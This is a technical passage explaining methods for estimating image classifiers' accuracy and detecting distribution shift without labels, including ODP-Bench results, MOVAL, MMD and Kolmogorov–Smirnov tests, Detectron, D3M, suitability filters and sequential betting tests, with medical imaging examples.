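Most of these methods were developed on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets, 27 of images and two of text, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated and by true accuracy and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. They compared rankings rather than measuring errors in percentage points because several methods output only a score. They called a method effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

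The table shows the four strongest methods. "Label stability" is the share of labels that stay the same when the image is slightly altered, and "agreement" is based on agreement on the line.

| Dataset and shift | ATC | Label stability | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, synthetic damage | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, synthetic damage | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
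| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert, X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

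Yu and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their conclusion that current methods work on synthetic damage but generally fail on natural shifts. Nine methods were effective on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, but at the highest severity only four were effective on ImageNet-C and two on a smaller version of it. Nine methods were effective on the natural shifts in NICO++, possibly because changing the background alters the mix of images more than the meaning of the labels. Over the 27 image datasets, agreement and COTT were each effective on 18, ATC on 17 and label stability on 15. None of the other six methods was effective on more than seven.

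Results were worst in the last three rows, where every test image belongs to a group for which a shortcut misleads. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so networks tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Methods that rely on confidence then count these mistakes as successes. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues ranked models separately on each of the seven classes in PACS, the dataset of objects in several artistic styles. These classes are also narrow groups, but they have no strong shortcut, and the average correlation over five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79. The comparison involves different images and models, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

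COTT has another problem on these groups. All the CelebA test images show blond people, who are a minority in the source data. Better networks answer "blond" more often, which moves their answers further from the source proportions. COTT treats that distance as error, so it ranks the best networks last.

Pretraining and architecture also affected the results. On PACS, ATC, label stability and COTT ranked models better when the networks had started from CLIP than from ordinary supervised pretraining, while agreement did best with supervised pretraining. Most methods did worse on a vision transformer than on a smaller convolutional network, with ATC the exception.

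As with accuracy on the line, a method can rank classifiers correctly and still greatly overestimate all their accuracies. The correlation also depends on whether the method is ranking test sets or classifiers. Deng and colleagues followed one ImageNet classifier at a time across 95 damaged test sets, and the nuclear norm's average rank correlation was 0.99. In ODP-Bench, which ranks 109 classifiers on ImageNet-C, it was 0.60. The first test is closer to what a hospital does when it monitors one classifier over time, and the second to what it does when it chooses between products.

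### Estimating each class separately

Medical datasets usually contain many images of common conditions and few of rare ones. Networks trained on them tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single correction for all classes can fail to fix either error.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 validation lesions "mole", with 97% average confidence and 95% accuracy. It labels another 100 "melanoma", with 42% average confidence and 60% accuracy. Overall confidence and accuracy are both 91.5%, so the confidence seems to need no correction. At a new clinic, the classifier labels 600 lesions "mole" and 400 "melanoma", with the same average confidence and accuracy for each label as before. Its overall accuracy is now 81%, but its average confidence is 75%. Correcting confidence separately for each label, by −2 points for "mole" and +18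 for "melanoma", gives an estimate of 81%.

MOVAL, a free software tool from Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, fits a separate temperature (for temperature scaling), offset (for DoC) or threshold (for ATC) for each predicted class. It also offers scores besides confidence, such as entropy, and averages the results of three methods. The combination of methods differs between tasks and metrics, so a user with a new task has to choose one.

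Corrected probabilities can also be used to estimate measures other than accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 1,000 lesions "melanoma", each with a corrected probability of 60%, and the other 900 each have a 2% probability of being melanoma. The expected number of melanomas is 60 in the first group and 18 in the second, or 78 in total. The classifier's estimated *precision*, the share of its melanoma labels that are right, is 60%, and its estimated *sensitivity*, the share of melanomas it finds, is 60/78, or 77%.

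The team tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings across six tasks. Three were classification tasks (skin lesions and versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with some classes made rare), and three involved outlining organs or lesions in MRI scans. The table gives average errors over the classification tasks, in percentage points.

| Measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
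| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

The paper's headline figure is a 43% cut in estimation error on real-world classification, which matches its result for skin lesions. For that test, the team trained on one collection and tested on seven from other institutions. The average error in estimated accuracy fell from 6.9 points, for ATC with temperature scaling, to 3.9. The cut is about 20% when compared with another existing combination, ATC with a score called energy, which had an error of 4.9 points. An error of 4 points is small enough to reveal a fall like the one at the invented clinic, from 92% to 71%. The errors in estimated sensitivity and precision are too large to tell whether a classifier is missing melanomas.

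Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL for acquisition shifts, such as a new scanner or protocol. They exclude changes in what the labels mean and changes in the patient population, such as different demographics or disease patterns. MOVAL tolerates some change in class frequencies but works best when they don't change. In a test with only the two rarest classes of the altered CIFAR-10, correcting each class separately still left a very large average error of 22 points, down from 27.

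A new hospital often has both a different scanner and different patients. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies cases where population changes and data quality problems occur together. It notes that research on estimating performance has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

For severe shifts, MOVAL's developers recommend labelling a small sample of target images. If a classifier's true accuracy at a clinic were 71%, labelling 100 random images would estimate it with an average error of about 3.6 points, whatever the kind of shift. That is close to MOVAL's error on skin lesions.

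## Can software tell that the incoming images have changed?

Labelling even 100 images takes an expert's time, so a clinic might prefer to do it only when the incoming images have changed. Shift detection compares a batch of new images with a batch from the source domain, without needing labels. It finds large changes quickly, but subtle ones may take thousands of images to detect, and an alarm does not show whether accuracy has fallen.

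### How a two-sample test works

A *two-sample test* starts from the *null hypothesis* that both batches come from the same population. It expresses the difference between them as one number, the *test statistic*, and raises an alarm if that number is larger than chance would usually produce.

Take the confidence scores from the previous section, ten from a company's validation images and ten from a clinic's target images. Only 10% of the validation scores are 0.70 or lower, compared with 40% of the clinic's. No other cut-off gives a gap larger than these 30 points. The largest gap is the statistic of the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*:

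Z = max |Fₛ(z) − Fₜ(z)| over all values of z

where Fₛ(z) and Fₜ(z) are the shares of source and target scores at or below z.

To check whether a 30-point gap is unusual, software can pool the 20 scores and split them at random into two groups of ten, many times. About 76% of the splits give a gap at least as large (this share is the *p-value*), so these scores are no evidence of a shift. With 100 images in each group and the same gap, the p-value would be below 0.1%.

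The user chooses a *significance level* α, usually 5%, and the test raises an alarm when the p-value is below it. If nothing has changed, α is the false-alarm rate, so at 5% a clinic that tested a new batch every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. *Power*, the probability of an alarm when the populations differ, increases with the number of images and the size of the difference. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, point out that no test can guarantee its performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the populations, because the difference between them might be very small.

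### Why pixels are a poor starting point

If software tested each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image at the 5% level, about 7,500 would give a p-value below 5% by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but each number would then need a p-value below about one in three million to count as changed. A small change spread over many pixels might never produce a p-value that low.

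Combining all the pixels into one measure of distance has a similar problem, because every unchanged pixel adds noise. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) showed that, in fair comparisons between dimensions, the power of tests based on such distances falls polynomially as the number of dimensions grows. Monitoring software therefore usually reduces each image to a few numbers first.

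### Testing the classifier's outputs

A classifier reduces each image to a few numbers. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proposed comparing these numbers for source and target images, a method they called *black-box shift detection*. They imagine a pneumonia classifier that gives a positive result for about 0.1% of patients for several months, and then for 5% of them in one week in January. Since the classifier is the same, the X-rays must have changed.

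Under label shift, software can detect the change by comparing the frequencies of the predicted labels. Lipton and colleagues proved that these frequencies change if and only if the class frequencies do, provided that every target class occurs in the source data and the classifier's predictions differ enough between classes. Under other shifts, a change in the outputs still means that the images have changed, but the images can also change without affecting the outputs.

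A more sensitive version uses the probabilities of all the classes. For the seven types of skin lesion, it works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on source images kept out of training and on the new images.
2. For each type of lesion, compare the two lists of probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This gives seven p-values.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/7, or about 0.7%.

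Without the correction in the last step, seven independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 30% of the time.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing each number separately can miss a change in how the numbers are related. Suppose half the images in each domain are bright and half are sharp, but the bright images are sharp in the source domain and blurred in the target domain. Neither brightness nor sharpness has changed on its own.

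*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues developed into a test, compares whole lists of features. It uses a *kernel*, a measure of similarity such as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

The kernel is 1 if two images have identical features and approaches 0 as their features move apart, at a rate set by σ. With x and x′ standing for different source images, and y and y′ for different target images, the statistic is

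MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 within each domain but 0.4 between them. Then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Random splits of the pooled images give the p-value, as before. With this kernel, the MMD between two populations is zero only if their features have the same distribution, so the test can detect any difference between the two distributions given enough images.

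Comparing 1,000 source images with 1,000 target images requires computing about two million similarities, and doubling both numbers quadruples the work. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used an approximation whose computing time grows only in proportion to the amount of data, and tested it on an online shop's table of 137.5 million rows.

### Which method detects the most shifts?

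In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They changed the test set by adding noise to the images, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, by altering them to fool a network, or by removing images of one class. They varied the strength of each change or applied it to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned.

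The table shows how often each method detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts, at a significance level of 5%. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, here 32. A *domain classifier* is a network trained to distinguish source images from target images. If it does better than chance on images it was not trained on, the domains differ.

| What the test compares | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
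|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Output of an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Output of an untrained autoencoder | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Guesses of a domain classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Predicted labels only | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

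The classifier's probabilities worked best overall, and any existing classifier can provide them. Using them, the test detected more than half of the large shifts with 20 images, but it needed 500 images to do the same for medium shifts and 10,000 for small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected weak noise only 10% of the time.

Black-box shift detection was designed for label shift, yet with 10,000 images it detected that images of one class were missing 70% of the time. That average includes cases where only a tenth of the class was missing, which lowers that class's share of the images from about 10% to 9%. When Pullu and colleagues repeated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD tests, the detection rates they got differed from the published ones by only 3 to 5 points on average.

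On medical images, the best test depends more on the type of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* reports that tests on the classifier's outputs were best at detecting changes in how common a disease was. But with 250 mammography exams, these tests detected only 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. The researchers therefore ran both kinds of test and applied one Bonferroni correction across all the p-values.

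They also used the tests to identify the type of shift. After an alarm, they estimated the new class frequencies, resampled the source images to match, and tested the features again. If the difference disappeared, they attributed it to label shift. If it remained, the appearance of the images had changed too. This would not work for the invented hospital, where scans are only recorded as dark or light, because label shift could explain most proportions of dark scans. More detailed features can rule out such explanations.

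In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 retinal images and got their best results with a domain classifier, one of the weaker methods in Rabanser and colleagues' study. With 1,000 training images from each domain, the classifier detected a change in image quality 14% of the time from 10 further images, 81% from 100 and 100% from 500. A change in the mix of male and female patients was much harder to detect, and people cannot see a patient's sex in these images. Even with 30,000 training images, which a small clinic could take years to collect, the classifier detected this change 79% of the time, and no other method succeeded.

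### How long an alarm takes

Almansour and Tonguz (2026) studied this delay with aerial images in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three networks on RESISC45, a collection of labelled scenes, and tested them on the matching classes in UCMerced, a separate collection.

| Network | Accuracy on RESISC45 | Accuracy on UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
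| ResNet-18 | 98.2% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.8% | 91.5% |

They then ran two free monitoring tools, Alibi Detect and NannyML, on the networks' features in batches, or *windows*, of 16, 32 and 64 images. With ResNet-18, the tools generally detected a larger share of shifted windows when the windows were larger. The Cramér–von Mises test in Alibi Detect, which adds up the gaps between two cumulative curves instead of taking the largest, already did well with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance did badly with small windows but improved with larger ones. These detection rates cover only shifted windows and don't measure false alarms, so a tool that raised an alarm for every window would score 100%.

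The delay is the time to fill a window plus the time to run the test. A drone that takes a photograph every two seconds fills a window of 16 images in about half a minute and one of 64 in about two minutes. Almansour and Tonguz measured only the time to run the test, because the time to fill a window depends on the application. The same Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi Detect than in NannyML. Detectors for single images don't have to wait for a window, but their AUROC for distinguishing the two collections was only 71% to 77%.

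Hospitals may have to wait much longer to detect a change. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) gradually increased the share of men in sets of chest X-rays. Their test never reached significance with 500 images, but with 4,000 it did once the increase reached 40%. They note that collecting 4,000 new X-rays could take days at a large provider and months at a small one.

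### An alarm does not mean that accuracy has fallen

These tests respond to any difference, whereas some newer ones aim to detect only a loss of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues compared photographs of objects seen from one side (the source domain) with photographs of them seen from the other (the target domain). The tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also detected a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Larger batches make such alarms more common, because they give the test enough power to detect differences too small to matter.

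Kore and colleagues saw the same thing in 239,235 X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Their test detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC for 14 other conditions hardly changed. They still consider such alarms useful, because a hospital can use them to decide when new labels are worth paying for.

The size of a shift is no better guide to harm. In Guan and Zhou's study of PathGen-CLIP, AUROC fell by about 25 points at one new hospital and rose slightly at the other. They measured how much batches of 5,000 tissue images from each hospital differed from the reference images, then divided the result by the ordinary variation between reference batches. MMD was about 25 times the ordinary level at both hospitals. Another measure, the Mahalanobis distance, was about 130 times the ordinary level where performance fell and 270 times where it didn't.

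They also tried an indicator based on the model's outputs. If p is the predicted probability of a tumour, the indicator is

2 × average of |p − 0.5|

The indicator is 1 if every prediction is certain and 0 if every prediction is 50–50. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in every batch from the first hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 in every batch from the second, so it moved in the same direction as performance. With two classes, however, it is average confidence on a different scale, so a drop of 0.05 to 0.06 means that average confidence fell by only about 3 points, while AUROC fell by 25. The test also covered only two hospitals, and the indicator would fail wherever a shortcut led the model to make wrong predictions with high confidence.

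Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* that a test can respond to a harmless change. The last layer of a chest X-ray classifier turned 1,024 features into 18 outputs, so the features could move in many directions without affecting any output. In six experiments, the team moved the features in such directions. A test on the features raised an alarm every time, while a test on the outputs never did.

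They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran both tests on two classifiers. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. On unaltered images, both rates were between 3% and 7%. Changes in the outputs better indicated how much the predicted probabilities had worsened, but changes in the features best predicted the loss of AUROC. A hospital would therefore have to decide which kind of decline matters before choosing a test.

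### Changes that leave the images as they were

Concept shift can lower accuracy without any change in the images. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls this "real drift" and calls a change in the inputs "virtual drift". Monitoring without labels can detect only virtual drift.

If the images have the same distribution as before, any number that software computes from them also has the same distribution as before, including features, probabilities and test statistics. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this for software that makes risk decisions. Its monitoring measures did not change at all under pure concept shift.

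In the earlier example of a new guideline for lung nodules, the scanners and patients stay the same, so a test at the 5% level would still raise an alarm for about one batch in 20, as it did before. Adding the classifier's predicted labels to the comparison wouldn't help, because they don't change either.

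## Can an alarm be made to sound only when accuracy falls?

A shift is harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than a tolerance the user chooses, such as five percentage points. An ideal alarm would sound for every harmful shift and no others, without needing labels for the new images.

No alarm can do this for every kind of shift. The second invented hospital's unlabelled scans were consistent with an accuracy of either 83% or 72%, compared with 80% at the source. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm should stay silent in the first case and sound in the second, but the scans are the same in both. Every method therefore has to assume something about the shift or use some labels.

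### The disagreement principle

Suppose every A pill in a factory's training photographs is white and round, and every B pill is yellow and oval. A classifier that uses only colour and one that uses only shape then both label every training photograph correctly. If a new batch contains round yellow pills, the two classifiers will disagree about them, and the training photographs don't show which label is correct. If the new batch contains only the familiar pills in slightly dimmer light, the classifiers will still agree.

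Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. They train a second classifier, g, of the same type and on the same source images as the classifier in use, f, but also train g to disagree with f on the new, unlabelled images. If g can disagree on many of the new images and still do as well as f on source images, the source data do not determine the labels of those new images.

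For source images, g's training penalty is the usual −ln p for the true label. For a new image, it is

(1 / (N − 1)) · Σ −ln p_c, summed over every class c except the one f chose

where N is the number of classes and p_c is the probability g gives to class c. Suppose f labels a photograph "cat". If g gives 93.6% to cat, 4.7% to dog and 1.7% to fox, the penalty is 3.6. If g gives almost nothing to cat and splits the rest evenly between dog and fox, it is 0.7.

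Training has to put agreement on source images first, because otherwise g could disagree everywhere. With 50 new images, Ginsberg and colleagues give each a weight of 1/51, so disagreeing on all 50 counts for less than classifying one more source image correctly. They then train further classifiers, each of which only has to disagree on the new images where the earlier ones still agreed with f.

The new classifiers can disagree with f even on ordinary source images, because some of those images are borderline. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure on source images that f has not seen. It raises an alarm if, for example, the new classifiers can disagree with f on 6 of 50 unseen source images but on 30 of 50 new images.

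The theorem behind the test shows that a large enough excess of disagreement means the images have changed, but not that accuracy has fallen. A classifier that goes by shape could label every round yellow pill correctly, and Detectron could still find a colour-based rival that disagrees. The test can also miss a real fall in accuracy. If training always produces classifiers that go by colour, g may never learn the shape rule, and the test will stay silent while f mislabels the pills.

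### D3M: measuring disagreement without retraining

Detectron needs the original training images and a new round of training for every batch. Hospitals may not be allowed to keep patients' images for this purpose, and retraining a large network takes time. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a method called D3M that avoids both. It has three steps:

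1. **Train.** The developer trains a network with a probabilistic last layer, which computes a bell curve of possible logits for each class instead of a single logit. The network averages the resulting probabilities over many random draws from these curves and picks the class with the highest average.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a batch of m held-out source images. For each image it draws random logits, converts them into probabilities and picks a label at random according to those probabilities. It does this 5,000 times for the whole batch and records the highest disagreement rate between the random labels and the network's own labels. It then repeats the step until it has 1,000 such maximum rates.
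3. **Deploy.** The software computes the same maximum for m new images. It raises an alarm if the result is in the top 10% of the source maximums.

If ȳᵢ is the network's own label for image i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the label from draw k, the recorded number is

φ = max over k of (number of images with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ) / m

If every prediction in a batch of 50 has 90% confidence, the highest of the 5,000 disagreement rates is typically about 14 out of 50. At 80% confidence, the highest rate is typically about 21 out of 50. If the highest rate was below 16 out of 50 in nine in ten source batches, the batch with 80% confidence would trigger an alarm.

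This example also shows that D3M can miss a shortcut that produces confident mistakes. D3M has a temperature setting, as in temperature scaling. When the temperature is 1, a random label differs from the network's own with a probability of exactly 1 minus the confidence, so the result depends only on the confidence scores in the batch.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on CIFAR-10.1 (the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set) and on Camelyon17's tissue images from a new hospital. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm. The last method is black-box shift detection, the standard test on a classifier's outputs.

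| Images per batch | CIFAR-10.1: D3M | CIFAR-10.1: Detectron | CIFAR-10.1: output test | Camelyon17: D3M | Camelyon17: Detectron | Camelyon17: output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| 20 | 45% | 54% | 5% | 93% | 100% | 38% |
| 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| 100 | 91% | – | – | 100% | – | – |
| 200 | 99% | – | – | 100% | – | – |

Both disagreement methods need far fewer images than the output test, especially on CIFAR-10.1. But D3M's figures are flattering, because the team counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on source images, and repeated the training until they had ten. They also chose the settings that detected the shifted images most often, which a hospital could not do before a shift happened.

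Both image tests also used shifts known to be harmful, so they cannot show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. The team tested this on hospital records. A network trained on older records to predict deaths within 14 days lost little or no performance over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. The team also trained a network on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing shares of patients over 85. Its performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

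### What D3M's theorem assumes

The theorem covers two-class problems in which each image's correct label does not change, so it excludes concept shift. It describes an ideal D3M that searches every classifier with a low source error, but the real D3M only samples from its last layer.

Let εₚ be the highest rate at which any of those classifiers can disagree with the one in use on source images, and let ε_q be the highest rate on target images. If ε_q is larger than εₚ, the ideal D3M will detect the shift with high probability, given enough images. If a harmful shift leaves ε_q no larger than εₚ, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate no matter how many images arrive. This failure is more likely when the classifier in use was poor to begin with, because the other classifiers could then already disagree with it on many source images.

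The theorem also defines harm as a rise in disagreement, so it still has to connect disagreement to accuracy. If accuracy has fallen, the rule that gives the true labels is itself a rival that disagrees more on the target images, provided that the search includes it. To infer a loss of accuracy from disagreement, however, the paper requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the source error and κ is the most that the probability of any set of images can change between the domains. The images on which two classifiers disagree are one such set, so the rate can never rise by more than κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. The guarantee against false alarms therefore applies only when no good rival disagrees more than before, which is a stricter condition than unchanged accuracy.

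*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to models that make predictions from tables. The method briefly trains such a model to disagree with its own predictions on new rows while keeping its predictions on a few labelled source rows correct. If the model can do both easily, the new rows probably differ from the source. Over 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 alternatives on harmful shifts and had the best balance on harmless ones. The paper's theorem covers only severe shifts, and none of the ten datasets checked met its condition.

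### The suitability filter: approval instead of alarm

An ordinary alarm stays silent when it has too few images to detect anything, and staff may mistake that silence for approval. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead describes software that returns "suitable" only if the evidence indicates that accuracy has not fallen by more than a margin m, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

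The filter starts with a *correctness predictor*, a simple formula that estimates the chance a prediction is right. Its inputs are 12 numbers computed from the classifier's outputs, such as the confidence, the entropy and the difference between the two highest logits. The developer fits the formula on labelled source images kept apart from the training and test sets. Averaging its results over a set of images gives an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on that set.

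The filter then compares the average for the test images, μₛ, with the average for the user's images, μₜ, in a *non-inferiority test*. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The null hypothesis is that the new images are too hard for the classifier:

μₜ < μₛ − m

The filter returns "suitable" only if it can reject this hypothesis, usually at the 5% level.

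Suppose the invented skin-lesion classifier has a margin of five points. The predictor's average is 92% on the company's 1,000 test images, which puts the limit at 87%, and 89% on the clinic's 1,000 images. If the chances vary between images with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.67 points. The clinic's average is two points, or three standard errors, above the limit, so the filter returns "suitable". With only 50 images from the clinic, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the result would be "inconclusive".

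Both the 1,000-image result and the 89% estimate are wrong, because the classifier's true accuracy at the clinic is 71%. The test limits only sampling error, so it cannot correct a predictor that overestimates accuracy on the new images.

Pouget and colleagues show how to repair the guarantee. Let δₛ and δₜ be the amounts by which the predictor overestimates accuracy in the source and target domains. The filter should then use the margin

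m′ = m + δₛ − δₜ

At the clinic δₛ is 0 and δₜ is 18 points, so m′ is −13 points. The filter could never approve the classifier, because the predictor's average for the clinic would have to be 13 points higher than for the test images, or 105%. But δₜ is the difference between estimated and true accuracy at the clinic, so measuring it requires labels. Pouget and colleagues recommend occasionally collecting a small labelled sample from users. They state that without such information, no limit on the rate of wrong approvals is possible.

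### 29,000 experiments on satellite images

The team ran nearly 29,000 experiments on FMoW, the WILDS collection of satellite images, with a margin of zero and no correction for δₜ. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy on the user's images was more than three points lower than on the test images, and the filter never returned "suitable". When accuracy was more than three points higher, it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time. Most mistakes occurred when the two accuracies were close. On images from later years than the training data, it returned "suitable" in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen.

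The roughly 29,000 experiments are not fully independent, because they reuse the same 46 groups of user images and three trained networks with 210 ways of dividing up the source images. They are good evidence about this collection, but weaker evidence about the method in general than 29,000 separate tests would be.

The zero margin also matters. On FMoW the predictor often overestimated accuracy on the user's images, and by more as true accuracy fell. But its estimate still fell, and with a zero margin that is enough for a correct answer. At the skin-lesion clinic, the estimate fell by three points while accuracy fell by 21, so a filter with no margin would withhold approval, but one with a five-point margin would grant it.

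Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and excluded label shift. The filter also tests average accuracy, so it could pass a classifier that fails on a small group of patients.

### Why a daily test produces false alarms

The tests so far compare one batch with the source. A clinic that repeats such a test every day gives it a new chance of a false alarm each time. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k tests at the 5% level is

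1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after 10 days, 79% after 30 and 99% after 90. Testing all the images collected so far, rather than just the latest batch, doesn't solve the problem, because each test is another chance to cross the threshold.

With the Bonferroni correction, each test in a year of daily testing would have a significance level of 0.014%, so the alarm would need much stronger evidence to sound on any one day. The user also has to decide in advance how many tests there will be. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out that batch tests also require the user to choose the batch size before knowing how many images it will take to detect the shift.

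*Sequential* methods solve this by limiting the chance of a false alarm ever occurring, however long the monitoring lasts, so the user can check after every image.

### Betting that something has changed

One sequential method works like a series of bets. Suppose the skin-lesion classifier's source error rate is 8%, and a dermatologist labels randomly chosen photographs from the clinic, one at a time. The software starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the error rate has risen to 29%. It multiplies the money by 0.29/0.08 = 3.63 whenever the classifier is wrong and by 0.71/0.92 = 0.77 whenever it is right.

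If the error rate is still 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 3.63 + 0.92 × 0.77 = 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by c in a fair game to at most 1/c. If the alarm sounds at 20 dollars, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even over many years. If the error rate is 29%, the money reaches 20 dollars after about 20 labelled photographs on average.

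Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, place such bets on p-values. For each new image, the software computes a score that is high when the classifier does badly on the true label. The p-value is roughly the share of scores, including those of the source images, that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The software multiplies its money by

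1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45 and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Mathematicians call the running total in a fair game a *martingale*.

An ordinary bet of this kind would also respond to harmless shifts, so WATCH runs two games. One uses only the images, and the other also uses the true labels. If the first detects a change in the images, the second starts to reweight the source scores to match the new mix, as in importance weighting. After a mild shift, the reweighted scores still fit the new data and the alarm stays silent, but if they do not fit, it sounds. If the alarm sounds when no change in the images has been detected, this points to concept shift. If it sounds after such a change, this suggests that the new images are too different from the source images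 for reweighting to work.

WATCH can therefore catch failures that occur without any change in the images, but it needs the true label of every image it monitors. Early versions of the paper omitted an assumption that the theory needs. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and report that their experimental results are unaffected.

### Tracking the error rate

Other sequential methods follow the error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm when

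Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance

where U₀ is an upper limit on the source error rate and Lₜ is a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. The lower limit is a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs true labels.

An average over the whole period responds slowly after a long run of good results. Suppose the source error rate is 8% and the tolerance is five points, so the limit is 13%. After 1,000 images at 8%, the error rate jumps to 29%. Even if the error rates were known exactly, the average would pass 13% only after another 313 images. If the jump came after 10,000 images instead, it would take 3,125. Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart would be a new test with its own chance of a false alarm.

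Amoukou and colleagues adapted this method to work without labels for the new images. They use labelled source images to train a second model to predict the classifier's error on each image. They then choose a threshold so that at least 80% of the source images with predicted errors above it actually have high errors, and monitor the share of new images with predicted errors above that threshold.

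Suppose the model flags 10% of source images, with real errors making up 8% of all source images and false flags the other 2%. If it later flags 25% of new images, the software subtracts 2 percentage points for false flags and calculates that at least 23% of the new images are real errors, before allowing for sampling error. The software raises an alarm because 23% is far above 8%. This calculation assumes that false flags are no more common than before, so a new camera that makes easy images look difficult can cause a false alarm.

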